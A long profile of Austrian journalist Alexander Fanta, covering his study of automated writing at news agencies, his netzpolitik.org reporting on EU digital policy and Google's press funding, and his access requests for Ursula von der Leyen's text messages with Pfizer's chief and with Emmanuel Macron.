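# Alexander Fanta: career and reporting of an Austrian journalist on EU technology policy

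## Who is Alexander Fanta, and how did he come to report on technology?

Alexander Fanta is an Austrian journalist who reports on technology companies, their lobbying in Brussels and the secrecy of EU institutions. He was EU correspondent of netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, and later joined Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet. He is best known for his complaint about the refusal of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to release text messages sent by its president, Ursula von der Leyen. In their 2025 programme, the organisers of Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists, credited the complaint with setting off the "Pfizergate" affair.

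### Early career

Alexander Fanta came to technology reporting late in his career. The Reuters Institute's *Alexander Fanta*, an undated profile from his time as a fellow in Oxford, describes him as a foreign affairs journalist who has covered elections, migration and the eurozone debt crisis, and does not use the word "technology". According to the profile, he published his first story in a local paper at 18. He then worked for various newspapers and magazines while studying for a master's degree in political science at the University of Vienna, which he completed in 2009.

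It is less clear which newspapers and magazines he worked for. *Alexander Fanta*, a profile by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation affiliated with Germany's Green party, describes him as a former reporter for the Viennese daily *Der Standard* but gives no dates. He may have worked there as a student or between finishing his degree and 2011. The other profiles do not mention the job.

Fanta's career is better documented from 2011. He worked at the Austrian Press Agency (APA), the national wire service, from 2011 to 2017, according to the European Journalism Observatory, a network of research institutes that has published his articles. He covered the international organisations based in Vienna, including the United Nations bodies and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the negotiations there on the Iran nuclear agreement. He also wrote in English for *Metropole*,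 a local magazine. Around the time of the 2014 European Parliament election, he was a correspondent in the agency's Brussels office. The Reuters Institute does not specify how long this first spell in Brussels lasted.

Fanta's interest in technology grew out of his work with APA's software. He recalled in *Putting Europe's Robots on the Map* (2017) that he tinkered with the algorithms that sent other agencies' stories to the right desks, and thought about how to automate the labelling of stories. A friend, Julian Ausserhofer, suggested that he write about automated journalism, news text that software produces from structured data such as sports results or election returns. He pursued the subject as a journalist fellow at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford for two terms in 2017.

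Google paid for the fellowship through the Digital News Initiative, a programme it began in 2015 to fund European news publishers and journalism projects. The title page of Fanta's paper names the initiative as sponsor, but the paper does not mention Google again. Three years later, he criticised the programme in a study he co-wrote on Google's funding of the press.

### The study of automated journalism

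Fanta wanted to know what kind of content news agencies automate and how they do it. No one had yet compared the agencies' projects comprehensively. He got answers from fourteen European agencies and the Associated Press (AP) in the United States. Five of the fifteen gave telephone interviews and ten replied by email, some only in part. Another eight never answered. The fifteen included his own employer, APA. He also interviewed three academic researchers and a media consultant.

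| Use of automated text in early 2017 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| In use | Reuters, AP, AFP (France), dpa (Germany), APA (Austria), ANP (Netherlands), NTB (Norway), TT (Sweden), Ritzau (Denmark) |
| In preparation | STT (Finland), PA (United Kingdom) |
| Tried for one election, then dropped | Lusa (Portugal) |
| None | Efe (Spain), Ansa (Italy), CTK (Czech Republic) |

The technique was simple. Someone wrote the sentences in advance with gaps for names and numbers, and software filled the gaps. The software also compared each result with its forecast to determine whether the company had beaten expectations. Fanta reprints an example from the AP, a report on a quarter's results at Wal-Mart. The company made a profit of $1 a share, against analysts' average forecast of 96 cents, and had revenue of $117.54 billion, against a forecast of $117.63 billion. The software therefore reported that profit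 had surpassed the forecast and revenue had fallen short. Neil Thurman, who researches computational journalism at LMU Munich, told Fanta that this was "a sort of a glorified mail merge" and that it had been feasible in the 1990s.

The method was simple, but it worked at scale. The AP had expanded its earnings coverage from 400 companies to about 3,700. Reuters sent out 950 alerts and 400 stories a day without an editor checking them, and at least four other agencies also published some material unchecked. NTB was building a program to report all 20,000 league football matches played in Norway each year. Seven of the nine agencies that used automation applied it to finance or sport, where others already kept the results in tables.

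The programs seldom went beyond the new figures. Only Reuters and NTB reported that theirs could compare new data with historical data and generate a statement from the comparison. Lisa Gibbs of the AP said her agency had deliberately avoided this because greater sophistication raised the chance of error. Reuters, the AP and NTB usually labelled automated stories, but Reuters did not label its one-line alerts, and at least two agencies published stories written partly from templates without mentioning the software.

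The evidence on jobs is thin. No agency gave the cost of labour as a reason to automate, and at least six had automated to create a new product or greatly expand an old one. The AP calculated that automated earnings reports had saved the work of three full-time employees, whom it moved to other tasks. Reg Chua of Reuters insisted that automation was not cheap, since someone has to maintain and monitor it. But these managers were speaking on the record to a reporter from another agency, and they had little reason to volunteer that they hoped to employ fewer people. Fanta himself expected automation to break the link between the amount of news and the number of journalists needed to produce it, which would let publishers in financial trouble keep up their output with a shrinking staff. Nieman Lab (2017), a Harvard site on the future of news, nevertheless presented the study as reassurance that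 robots were not coming for reporters' jobs, "at least not yet".

According to Fanta, automation was limited mainly by access to data. At least four of the agencies depended on outside suppliers, and at least two of them paid for the data; Reuters, which gathers its own financial data, was the exception. Suppliers can raise their prices or restrict access when publication no longer suits them, and a sports association or government office may well have motives for restricting it. Thurman asked what would stop Manchester United from turning its match data into stories itself and bypassing the news agency. Fanta concluded that agencies should develop their own capacity to handle data. He also argued that governments could help by publishing official figures in a regular, machine-readable form, and by requiring companies to file their earnings the same way. These proposals on disclosure are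 closer to his later work than the paper's discussion of newsroom software.

The other obstacle was the newsroom hierarchy. Gibbs told Fanta that managers wanted projects that would yield thousands of stories, and that a script for fifty employment reports a month was not worth the AP's time. Managers with this attitude can miss useful small projects, as happened at Efe. Its management reported no automation, and the survey lists the agency under "none", but its Washington bureau was using a program for the monthly American unemployment and oil figures. Jairo Mejia, a former correspondent there, had written it on his own initiative. Fanta uses this case to argue for giving journalists the tools and training to automate their own routine work. The case is also a reason to treat his table with caution, since it relies on what agencies told him. He acknowledged that he had not examined the automated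 stories or asked what readers thought of them.

Automated writing has since become less dependent on tables because generative AI can work from ordinary prose. Keystone-SDA, the Swiss news agency behind *Tool, Not Replacement*, has been testing one program that drafts police reports from press releases and another that writes from whatever documents an editor supplies.

After Oxford, Fanta worked in Zurich on a project on automatically generated texts for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Swiss daily. The European Journalism Observatory mentions the project without a date. Fanta's undated slides for a talk on robot journalism and finance, *Roboterjournalisten und der Finanzmarkt*, place it after the fellowship and before netzpolitik.org. Neither source describes what the project produced. The slides repeat the Oxford paper's main argument, that structured data is the key resource, but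 more confidently. They claim that the future belongs to automated texts, though human reporters remain important, especially in financial journalism.

The slides' short autobiography ends with his work on bots and algorithms for netzpolitik.org, so he pursued the same interest in his next job. None of the profiles gives his start date there. Most place him in Brussels, but Nieman Reports' *Alexander Fanta* describes him as dividing his time between Brussels and Vienna.

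### The two outlets and their money

netzpolitik.org covers surveillance, data protection, platform regulation and related politics, mostly in German. Donations from readers pay for almost all of it, and anyone can read it free of charge. Its editors regard it as journalism but do not claim to be neutral: they are committed to digital rights and want to see them put into law. A reader of Fanta's articles from those years should know that his employer had a declared position on many of the laws he covered.

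Two Dutch journalists, Eric Smit and Arne van der Wal, conceived Follow the Money in late 2009 with a colleague, Mark Koster, and began publishing in March 2010. According to Nieman Lab's *Follow the Money is both good advice for journalists*, an article from about early 2017, it was a for-profit company in which Smit and van der Wal held 88 percent. It started with support from the government-financed Dutch Journalism Fund and for some years relied on income from advertising, workshops, consulting and investigations for other media. It began selling memberships in 2015. At the time of the article, about 3,000 members were paying €80 a year, only members could read its journalism, and the company had lost "a few hundred thousand" euros in the previous year.

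Follow the Money has also received funding from Google. Years before Fanta is known to have worked there, it was using €50,000 from the innovation fund of Google's Digital News Initiative and €60,000 from a Dutch fund to build a platform on which readers could take part in investigations. Van der Wal was already saying then that he wanted the company to manage without donations. Its membership has since grown a great deal. By September 2025 it had almost 50,000 paying members and had moved from freelancers to full-time staff, Liapeika reported in *Follow the Money has almost 50,000 paying members* (2025). Liapeika judged that expansion beyond the Netherlands was now its biggest challenge. Fanta's reporting on the EU is part of the company's international work.

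### How the EU makes laws and answers requests for documents

Most EU laws begin with the Commission, which alone has the general right to propose them. A proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states usually decide by qualified majority. That majority requires at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Parliament and the Council each draft amendments, and the law passes only if both approve the same text. Their negotiators meet with the Commission to agree on that text in closed sessions known as trilogues. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets aims that national parliaments must write into their own laws.

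Companies can lobby at each of these stages, but some stages are more public than others. Parliament's committees mostly debate in public. National officials do much of the Council's preparatory work in closed working groups, and the Commission keeps its drafts confidential until it publishes a proposal. A reporter who wants to know who influenced a text therefore depends on leaks or requests for access to documents.

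An access request is a formal request for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law. Any citizen or resident of the EU can make one without giving a reason. The regulation defines a document as content in any medium that concerns an institution's policies, activities or decisions. The institution has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It may refuse all or part of a request on listed grounds, including public security, international relations, privacy, commercial interests and the protection of its own decision-making. An overriding public interest in disclosure outweighs some of these grounds, such as commercial interests, but the regulation provides no such test for others, such as international relations and privacy.

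If an institution refuses a request, the applicant can ask it to reconsider by filing what the regulation calls a confirmatory application, and the same time limits apply again. If the institution still refuses or does not answer in time, the applicant can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whom the Parliament elects to investigate the EU's administration. The court can annul the refusal, but suing requires a lawyer and often takes more than a year.

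A complaint to the Ombudsman is free. The Ombudsman's staff can question the institution and inspect the disputed documents, including those the institution wants to keep confidential. If the inquiry finds maladministration, which means the institution has failed to act lawfully or to follow good administrative practice, the Ombudsman can recommend a remedy. The institution then has three months to respond with a detailed opinion. If it rejects the recommendation, the Ombudsman can publish a critical finding and, in important cases, send a special report to Parliament, but cannot order the institution to release documents.

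## What did he report from Brussels for netzpolitik.org?

Fanta worked for netzpolitik.org from 2018 to 2023 and was its Brussels correspondent from September 2018. The site gives these dates in an author note under the October 2021 podcast episode *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Fanta, Köver and Dinges). The last entry in his archive is a farewell review of calendar week 35, so he must have left around early September 2023.

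He covered platform rules, data protection, Europol's store of investigation data, the digital euro, the right to repair phones and the status of delivery riders. Several pieces were labelled as commentary, including one from July 2023 in which he called the Commission short-sighted for approving data transfers to the United States for a third time despite American mass surveillance. His news reports were more restrained, although their wording often made his sympathies clear.

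### Platforms, spyware and a well-paid MEP

Fanta followed the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users, through Parliament. In December 2021, he reported that a draft by MEPs would curb data collection for advertising and ban "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users' choices, but that the MEPs had not dared to ban personalised advertising outright. A month later, as it entered negotiations with national governments, Parliament demanded that advertisers stop using data on religion, political views or sexual orientation. When the Greens proposed requiring anyone who uploads to a pornography site to supply an email address and a mobile number, Fanta presented the proposal as a threat to anonymity.

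He covered the Media Freedom Act, an EU law to protect the press from political interference, for more than a year and a half. The Commission's proposal of September 2022 would have sharply restricted governments' use of spyware against journalists, though press freedom groups wanted more. The following spring, Fanta reported that a text the Council was discussing would allow such use if an overriding general interest required it. He called this a *Gummiparagraf*, a rubber clause, and warned that it could defeat the purpose of the law. In June, the governments agreed on an exception for national security that Germany and France had supported. One of his last reports for the site described MEPs preparing to fight it.

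In the summer of 2023, he wrote about Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament who worked on digital laws and was paid to advise companies in the digital sector. Four campaign groups complained about these jobs to Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and Fanta reported their demand to end the practice. According to Transparency International EU's *NGOs condemn MEP's side activities in complaint on conflict-of-interest risk*, Voss declared up to €6,000 a month from two jobs. He did freelance work on data protection law for the law firm Bietmann and sat on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), one of the four groups, put the Telekom fee at €500 to €1,000 a month, so the law firm may have paid most of the total.

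Voss had declared both jobs himself. The groups complained of a risk of conflicting interests and did not claim to have proof that he had done anyone a favour. But Transparency International EU noted that his meetings with Deutsche Telekom had disappeared from his online declaration. He had also met a PR firm affiliated with Bietmann while working on a law about companies' supply chain duties. Neither the law firm nor B-Connect, a consultancy the groups closely linked to it, appeared in the EU's lobby register.

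In September 2022, Fanta reported on Google News, where Google promised users "trustworthy" and "reliable" news. netzpolitik.org evaluated thousands of search results and found Chinese state propaganda and right-wing blogs known for false stories among the reputable sources, which contradicts that promise. The search results don't show how many people read the propaganda or whether they believed it.

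### *Google, the media patron*

Fanta's most substantial work in these years was a study of Google's payments to the press. He wrote it with Ingo Dachwitz, a communications scholar and journalist at netzpolitik.org. The Otto Brenner Foundation, the research foundation of the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, published it in October 2020 in cooperation with the German Trade Union Confederation.

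The question came from Fanta's own career. In the introduction to *Google, the media patron*, Fanta and Dachwitz (2020) disclose that Google had paid for his fellowship in Oxford and his stay at the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in the autumn of 2017, where he worked in digital product development. He had wondered what Google gained from this funding. The two published a first series of articles on the subject in 2018, and media in Austria and Switzerland used the data to analyse their own countries.

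#### Following the money

Google published descriptions of the projects it supported through the Digital News Initiative (DNI), but for most of them it gave only a size bracket. Fanta and Dachwitz used software to collect the entries for 645 projects from Google's website, then searched for the amounts and asked the recipients. They obtained exact figures for 295 projects. Some recipients cited business secrecy or said Google had forbidden them to disclose the amount, although the fund's terms contained no such rule.

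The estimates for the remaining projects used typical sums of €515,000 for a large grant, €200,000 for a medium one and €40,000 for a prototype. This brought the total to €140.4 million, close to the €140.7 million that Google reported. The match supports the method for Europe as a whole, but an individual estimate could still be wrong by hundreds of thousands of euros.

| Recipients | Projects | Estimated sum | Share of money |
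|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial media | 381 | €102.6 million | 73% |
| Organisations outside journalism | 145 | €21.5 million | 15% |
| Non-profit media | 42 | €6.7 million | 5% |
| Publicly funded media | 16 | €5.7 million | 4% |
| Universities and research centres | 17 | €2.3 million | 2% |
| Individuals | 41 | €1.6 million | 1% |

Three small projects could not be classified. Germany received the most money, €21.5 million, followed by France with €20.1 million and the United Kingdom with €14.9 million. Poland was the only eastern European country among the ten largest recipients. Half of the funded organisations were founded in 1996 or earlier, and those more than 20 years old received about 70 percent of the large grants. The biggest share by subject, 38 percent, went to data and automation, including the kind of robot journalism Fanta had studied in Oxford.

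*Der Spiegel* received about €1.5 million for two projects and was the only one of the ten biggest German recipients to disclose all its figures. *Handelsblatt* and Gruner + Jahr would not reveal theirs even when pressed.

The study contradicts its own data in two places. Its conclusions put the grants to the publishing groups DvH Medien, Funke and Gruner + Jahr at between €3 million and €10 million each, but its chapter on the fund gives Funke at most €2.6 million and Gruner + Jahr at most €2.3 million. It also states at one point that no non-profit journalists received grants, although it counts 42 projects at non-profit media. These errors don't change the main finding that most of the money went to established commercial publishers in western Europe.

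#### What Google got for it

Fanta and Dachwitz traced the programme to France, where politicians were discussing a tax on online advertising and publishers wanted payment for the use of their articles in search results. In 2013, Google agreed to a €60 million fund for the French press, which became the model for the DNI two years later. Madhav Chinnappa, the Google manager responsible for the DNI, told them that the political pressure had been "a bit of a wake-up call" and that the company had felt misunderstood. Asked whether the money was philanthropy or self-interest, he placed it "somewhere in the middle".

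Google also drew on these relationships in its lobbying. In June 2018, Chinnappa emailed a group of publishing managers in the initiative to warn them about the EU copyright reform, and suggested that anyone with strong feelings contact their MEP. The *Financial Times* had already reported the email. Fanta and Dachwitz added Google's confirmation that it supported European Innovative Media Publishers, a group that opposed the new right to payment for press articles. Almost all the media listed as the group's supporters had received DNI money. Fanta and Dachwitz also obtained Commission documents through access requests. At a February 2018 meeting with Mariya Gabriel, then a commissioner, Google's representatives cited their partnership with publishers while opposing new rules on disinformation.

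The study found no sign that Google had tried to buy coverage. In anonymous interviews with 14 publishing managers and 11 journalists, nobody reported an attempt to influence an article. One manager called influence "a very dangerous question" and insisted that the newsroom could not be manipulated. Others pointed to critical reports on Google that their outlets had published after taking its money. Several journalists worried about self-censorship. One imagined colleagues deciding not to "go overboard" because Google had paid for a great project. At one small outlet, journalists who wrote about Google were also running a project that Google funded.

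These interviews are better evidence of unease about Google's grants than of any change in coverage. More than half of the managers approached declined to take part, and those who did were unlikely to admit that a grant had softened their coverage. Finding out whether it had would require comparing articles about Google from before and after the grants. The paper recommended research into how coverage of the company had changed.

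Many of the managers said they could not have afforded their projects without the money, and Fanta and Dachwitz doubted that German publishers would have got so far with digital innovation on their own. They were more worried about the publishers' reliance on Google's technology. In a survey of 22 media companies, 18 used Google services such as Analytics to measure their audience and 15 earned revenue through its advertising network. Fanta and Dachwitz feared that Google could become the "operating system" of journalism and gain influence over content by controlling how publishers produce, distribute and sell it. The survey supports only part of this. They had invited 173 companies, and the 22 that replied were not a representative sample.

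Chinnappa rejected the idea that Google might capture the press. He argued that good journalists would remain independent whoever supplied their advertising technology, and that outsiders held the majority on the council that awarded the larger grants. Fanta and Dachwitz countered that, under the fund's terms, every final decision needed Google's approval and Google controlled whether council members were reappointed.

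The evidence suggests that Google's grants bought it goodwill and a hearing among publishers, some of whom then took its side. The press summary of *Google, the media patron* (2020) went further and compared the funding to "a pay-off to an outflanked rival". That comparison fits the evidence less well, because the publishers' associations kept lobbying for the right to payment, and it became part of the EU Copyright Directive over Google's opposition. The study acknowledges that Google lost that fight.

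Dachwitz and Fanta wanted Google to publish every grant in a database and publishers to disclose what they received. They also called for a debate on public funding for media innovation. Three days after the German edition appeared, Google released a final report with totals for each country, which they used in the English edition. They returned to the subject in a chapter of *Presse und Plattformen* on journalism's new dependence on the platforms (Dachwitz and Fanta, 2023). Fanta also reported that German publishers were earning little from the right they had won and that journalists in particular were losing out.

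### Artificial intelligence

AI was a small part of Fanta's work in Brussels. In 2018, he and Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and editor at netzpolitik.org, wrote about the German government's outline for a national AI strategy. In the headline, they highlighted the government's wish for *Sprunginnovation*, or innovation in leaps. FIfF, an association of German computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, reprinted the article in its magazine (FIfF, 2018).

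His fullest treatment of AI is the October 2021 podcast with Chris Köver, a colleague who covers surveillance technology and digital violence. The European Parliament had just passed a resolution on the use of AI in law enforcement. It called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as cameras that use facial recognition to identify passers-by, and opposed predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast who will offend or where. The episode's introduction conflated the resolution with the AI Act, the general law on AI that the Commission had proposed that April. Fanta distinguished the two, explaining that the resolution had no legal force but would probably shape Parliament's position on the Act. He added that months earlier MEPs had managed to agree only on a moratorium on facial recognition in public places.

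The arguments came mainly from two guests, Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, an association that campaigns on civil liberties online. Chander described Dutch systems that assessed whether young people might become criminals, using data such as school absences and whether a child had a single mother. She said the police already made more arrests in poor and migrant neighbourhoods, so the data directed them back to the same people. Jakubowska criticised iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded attempt to build a lie detector for border checks. She said it had no scientific basis and would be wrong to use on migrants even if it worked.

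Fanta asked about influence, as he had in the Google study: whether industry had shaped the Commission's draft of the AI Act, and whether some governments were putting innovation ahead of human rights. Chander answered that large technology companies could spend far more than civil society and had better access to officials. Fanta and his colleagues did not invite anyone from the police, a government or a company to reply, so the episode explains the case for a ban well but leaves out the opposing side's response.

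In September 2022, he reported on the Commission's plan for liability rules, using the examples of a self-driving car that crashes and a delivery drone that flies into a window. The proposal was meant to clarify who pays and to make it easier for injured people to sue.

In his AI coverage up to 2023, Fanta wrote about surveillance, discrimination, opaque decisions and compensation for accidents. He reported these risks more than he argued about them, and the strongest opinions in the podcast are those of his guests. He did not cover the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI systems or use them to cause a catastrophe. He also did not write regularly about the AI Act. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act in June 2023, but none of the last 15 pieces in his archive, which run from that May to his departure, is mainly about AI.

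### Access for journalists

In March 2018, the Commission refused Fanta press accreditation for the year, in a terse email that arrived more than six weeks after he applied. Fanta (2018) argued in *Why It Matters When The EU Denies Access To Journalists* that small media organisations had the same right to access as large ones. He wrote that media freedom suffers when decision-makers hinder the work of small outlets by claiming that they are not journalists.

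Fanta later argued that the EU institutions should give access to journalists working outside Brussels, in *Brussels Journalists Should Not Resist Sharing Their Access*, an essay for Nieman Reports, a Harvard magazine on journalism. Newsrooms in small or poor media markets often cannot afford a correspondent in Brussels. Ireland, Cyprus and the Baltic states had three or fewer accredited journalists each, and Malta had none. He addressed the essay to his fellow Brussels correspondents, who stood to lose some of their advantage, and assured them that the change would spread the burden of covering the EU without making their jobs obsolete.

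He expected it to give small newsrooms a little more to work with, but not to transform them. He also cited the Hungarian journalist András Pethő, who had pointed out that outsiders struggle to obtain inquiries by EU agencies and audits of how member states spend European funds.

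## How did his requests for Ursula von der Leyen's messages test EU transparency rules?

Fanta has twice requested messages from von der Leyen's phone. In 2021 he asked for her texts with the head of Pfizer, and in 2024, after moving to Follow the Money, he asked for a message from the French president. He obtained neither, but his complaints led the European Ombudsman to find maladministration in both cases and revealed how the Commission searches for and deletes messages.

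### The Pfizer messages

On 28 April 2021, the *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen had spent a month exchanging texts and calls with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive. The EU was about to order 1.8 billion doses of the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech, and the newspaper said this "personal diplomacy" had played a big role in the deal. According to Fortune (2022), the order was five times the size of Pfizer's agreement with the United States at the time.

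Fanta filed his access request on 4 May through AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests and the replies to them. The correspondence appears there as *Exchange between President Von der Leyen and Albert Bourla of Pfizer* (2021). He asked for text messages and other documents relating to the exchange since 1 January, and for an internal assessment of vaccine needs that the *Times* had mentioned.

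The Commission's Secretariat-General, which handles such requests, sent him three documents on 26 May. One summarised a videoconference between von der Leyen and the heads of pharmaceutical companies. The others were an email and the accompanying letter, which thanked her for visiting Puurs, the site of a Pfizer plant in Belgium. The reply did not address the text messages.

Two days later, Fanta asked the Commission to reconsider. He pointed out that the regulation defines a document by its content, "whatever its medium". In response to an earlier request of his, the Commission had said that a text message might qualify as a record "only in very exceptional circumstances". Fanta argued that a purchase worth several billion euros and so important to public health met that test. The Commission missed two deadlines and on 21 July replied that it held no such documents. Under its internal rules,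 staff register a document if it contains important information that is "not short-lived" or if it may require action.

Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 16 September 2021. In *Letter from the European Ombudsman to the European Commission*, O'Reilly (2021) asked the Commission to explain its policy on keeping text messages and to say whether, how and where it had searched for von der Leyen's.

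The Commission's answer about how it had searched for the messages decided the case. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal of public access to text messages* (2022), the Commission had asked the president's cabinet (her private office) to look only for documents that met the criteria for registration. Because the Commission did not register text messages in practice, the search was bound to find none, and O'Reilly considered that the Commission must have known this.

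On 26 January 2022, she found maladministration and recommended a new search that would include unregistered messages. If the cabinet found any, the Commission should assess whether it could release them. Fanta urged the Commission to comply. In a statement published by Access Info (2022), a group that campaigns for freedom of information and runs AsktheEU, he said that von der Leyen's phone must not be beyond scrutiny if she used it "to cut billion euro deals with pharma giants". His claim was conditional, and nobody outside the Commission and Pfizer is known to have read the texts.

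### Must an institution search for what it never registered?

The Commission at first denied that the law applied to text messages at all. On 18 January 2022, it told Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch MEP, that they were "short-lived and ephemeral" and fell outside Regulation 1049/2001. It dropped this position in its reply to O'Reilly's recommendation, which Vice-President Věra Jourová signed. There the European Commission reached the same result by a different route:

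1. A text message can be a document, because the definition depends on content and not on medium.
2. The regulation covers only documents in an institution's possession.
3. The Commission registers all documents within its responsibilities that contain important information and are not short-lived.
4. It does not keep the others, so they are not in its possession.
5. It therefore only needs to search the documents it has registered.

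The fourth step is the weak one because a message judged to be short-lived stays on a phone until a person or a program deletes it, and until then the Commission can find it. The reply also undermined the third step by conceding that staff might "erroneously" fail to register a relevant document, which they could then register later. A search confined to the register would miss any document left out by mistake.

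The Commission had a practical reason for relying on its register, since it receives many requests and cannot search every device for each one. But Fanta had named two people and a four-month period, and a newspaper had already reported the exchange. O'Reilly noted that the Commission could easily have checked whether it held these messages.

She reasoned that, legally, registration follows from a document's existence and is not a condition for it. A message's importance may determine whether officials should register it, but not whether the public can request it. In a separate inquiry, she was examining the wider question of which texts the institutions should register.

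The Commission had until 26 April to respond, but its reply became public only on 29 June. In it, the Commission did not say whether the cabinet had carried out the new search. Fanta noted that it was still unclear whether the messages existed. On 12 July 2022, O'Reilly, who had no power to make the Commission search for the messages, confirmed her finding of maladministration and closed the case.

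Access Info campaigned on the case with the petition group SumOfUs, and more than 130,000 people signed in support of O'Reilly's recommendation. In its June statement, Access Info (2022) described Fanta as a member of its International Advisory Board. He was the complainant in a dispute that he also had reason to cover as a reporter, and an adviser to one of the organisations campaigning on it. The official documents confirm his account of the refusal, so his case does not depend on the campaign's statements.

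### The *New York Times* in court

Matina Stevi, the *Times* journalist who had interviewed both von der Leyen and Bourla, requested all texts between the two from January 2021 onwards. She made her request on 11 May 2022, a year after Fanta's and more than three months after O'Reilly's recommendation. The Commission again replied that it held none, and Stevi and her newspaper sued. Fanta was not a party to the case.

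The General Court (2025) ruled in their favour on 14 May 2025. When an institution declares that it does not hold a document, EU courts presume that this is true. An applicant can rebut the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence, and the institution must then give a plausible explanation of why it does not have the document. It is not enough for the institution to say that the document is gone by the time it replies. The judges reasoned that an institution could otherwise escape its obligations by claiming that it could not find a document it had once held.

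Stevi had recordings of her interviews, while the Commission kept changing its account. It told the court in writing that it had "never denied" an exchange of texts, but at the hearing it would neither confirm nor deny one. It suggested that two busy people might have texted to arrange their calls.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Access to documents* (2025), the Commission had not explained what kind of search it had made, or where. It had not made clear whether the texts had been deleted, manually or automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. It had also failed to explain plausibly why messages about buying vaccines contained nothing important. The court annulled the Commission's refusal but did not order it to hand over the messages, an order that would have been pointless if they no longer existed.

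The judgment also casts doubt on the common account, reported by Fortune and Access Info, that von der Leyen herself revealed the texts to the *Times*. The newspaper admitted in court that its application had mistakenly attributed Bourla's statements to her, and the Commission pointed out that the interview transcripts mentioned the messages only once, in a remark by Bourla. The Commission argued from the same remark that the texts had played only a "peripheral role" in the talks, which nobody can check without the texts.

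The Commission then took a new decision on Stevi's request, which the European Ombudsman summarises in *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG on how the European Commission handled requests*. The Commission had now searched for the texts, including on von der Leyen's phone, and found nothing. It explained that her head of cabinet had concluded in the summer of 2021 that their content was short-lived and required no follow-up, so it had not retained them. *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased* (Cook, 2025) relayed the *Times*'s report that her top adviser had seen the messages.

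Fanta had requested the texts on 4 May 2021, before the head of cabinet assessed them that summer. If the head of cabinet had the texts in front of him at the time, they still existed after Fanta's request, and the Commission could have preserved them. The Commission has not established when they disappeared. Another member of the public complained about this in 2025, but the Ombudsman's office thought it unlikely that a new inquiry could reconstruct the events after four years. It accepted as plausible that the texts no longer existed.

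Fanta tried again on the day of the judgment. His *Pfizer text messages* shows that he requested any messages between von der Leyen and Bourla from the first half of 2021. The Commission asked for more time because it was still studying the ruling. AsktheEU lists the outcome as information not held.

Dataharvest's claim that Fanta's complaint set off "Pfizergate" is therefore only partly right. The *Times* revealed the exchange and won the binding judgment, using evidence that Fanta did not have. His complaint established that the Commission had denied holding the texts without properly looking for them. The court later took a similar view of the register, holding that the Commission "cannot rely solely on the absence of registration" to show that it did not hold the texts. Fanta quoted this passage to the Commission on the day of the judgment.

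### Macron's Signal message

He quoted the passage in support of a request that had gone unanswered for more than 15 months. In January 2024, *Politico* had reported that French president Emmanuel Macron had texted von der Leyen about the trade agreement the EU was negotiating with Mercosur, a South American bloc. Macron urged her to block it, according to heise online's *Signal Messenger*. Fanta requested the message on 31 January, the day after the report appeared. The Commission extended its deadline to 13 March, missed that too and then stopped responding. After he followed up on 14 May 2025, it gave him a decision on 28 July.

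This time, the Commission confirmed that the message had existed. Macron sent it on 28 or 29 January 2024 through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the app deleted it because von der Leyen's phone was set to make messages disappear. The Commission considered that it had no duty to register the message, because Macron had merely repeated a position France had already made public and the message had no particular administrative or legal effect.

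Fanta complained to the Ombudsman. He argued that even a repeated position can be significant when a head of state sends it personally to the Commission's president. The automatic deletion troubled him more. Euronews (2025) quoted him as writing on LinkedIn that nobody outside the Commission could now judge whether a message was worth keeping, and that judicial review had gone "poof – out of the window".

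The Commission justified automatic deletion mainly on security grounds. An internal checklist of 8 July 2022 recommended disappearing messages to prevent leaks, but the Commission's guidelines allowed staff to use Signal only for information that was already public. Fanta saw a contradiction, because leaked messages could do little damage if they contained nothing sensitive. The Commission could answer that deletion limits the harm when staff break the rules, but that would concede that important messages may pass through the app, which is the reason for wanting to preserve them. A spokesperson gave reporters a different explanation, saying that the messages disappeared "simply for memory reasons" and joking that the phone would otherwise go up in flames.

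Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, opened an inquiry on 19 September 2025. She hoped the case was recent enough to establish when Macron's message had been deleted, which was no longer possible in the Pfizer case. Fanta had requested the message only two or three days after it was sent. If the deletion timer on von der Leyen's phone was set for longer than that, the message was still there when he asked for it. The Commission refused to reveal the setting, again citing security.

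Some press accounts went further than the evidence. Eunews (2025) reported that von der Leyen and her head of cabinet, Bjoern Seibert, had apparently decided after Fanta's request came in not to register the message, and had therefore switched on the deletion feature. Fanta himself complained that the Commission had not clarified whether the two knew of his request when they discussed the message, and Anjinho's inquiry did not settle the point either.

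Anjinho published her findings in June 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, the Secretariat-General forwarded the request to the cabinet on 2 February 2024. The cabinet's archives team did not react, and the Secretariat-General never sent a reminder. The Commission partly blamed Fanta, saying he could have challenged its silence much earlier and had left his request "dormant". Fanta had waited 14 months after the last deadline, but Anjinho replied that an institution must answer even when it is late, and that the Commission was shifting responsibility for its own delay to the applicant.

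She found that the handling of the request was maladministration and recommended closer monitoring of requests that involve a commissioner's cabinet. She could not determine when the message was deleted or when the search took place, which she considered a problem in itself. She therefore did not find that the Commission had deleted the message after receiving the request.

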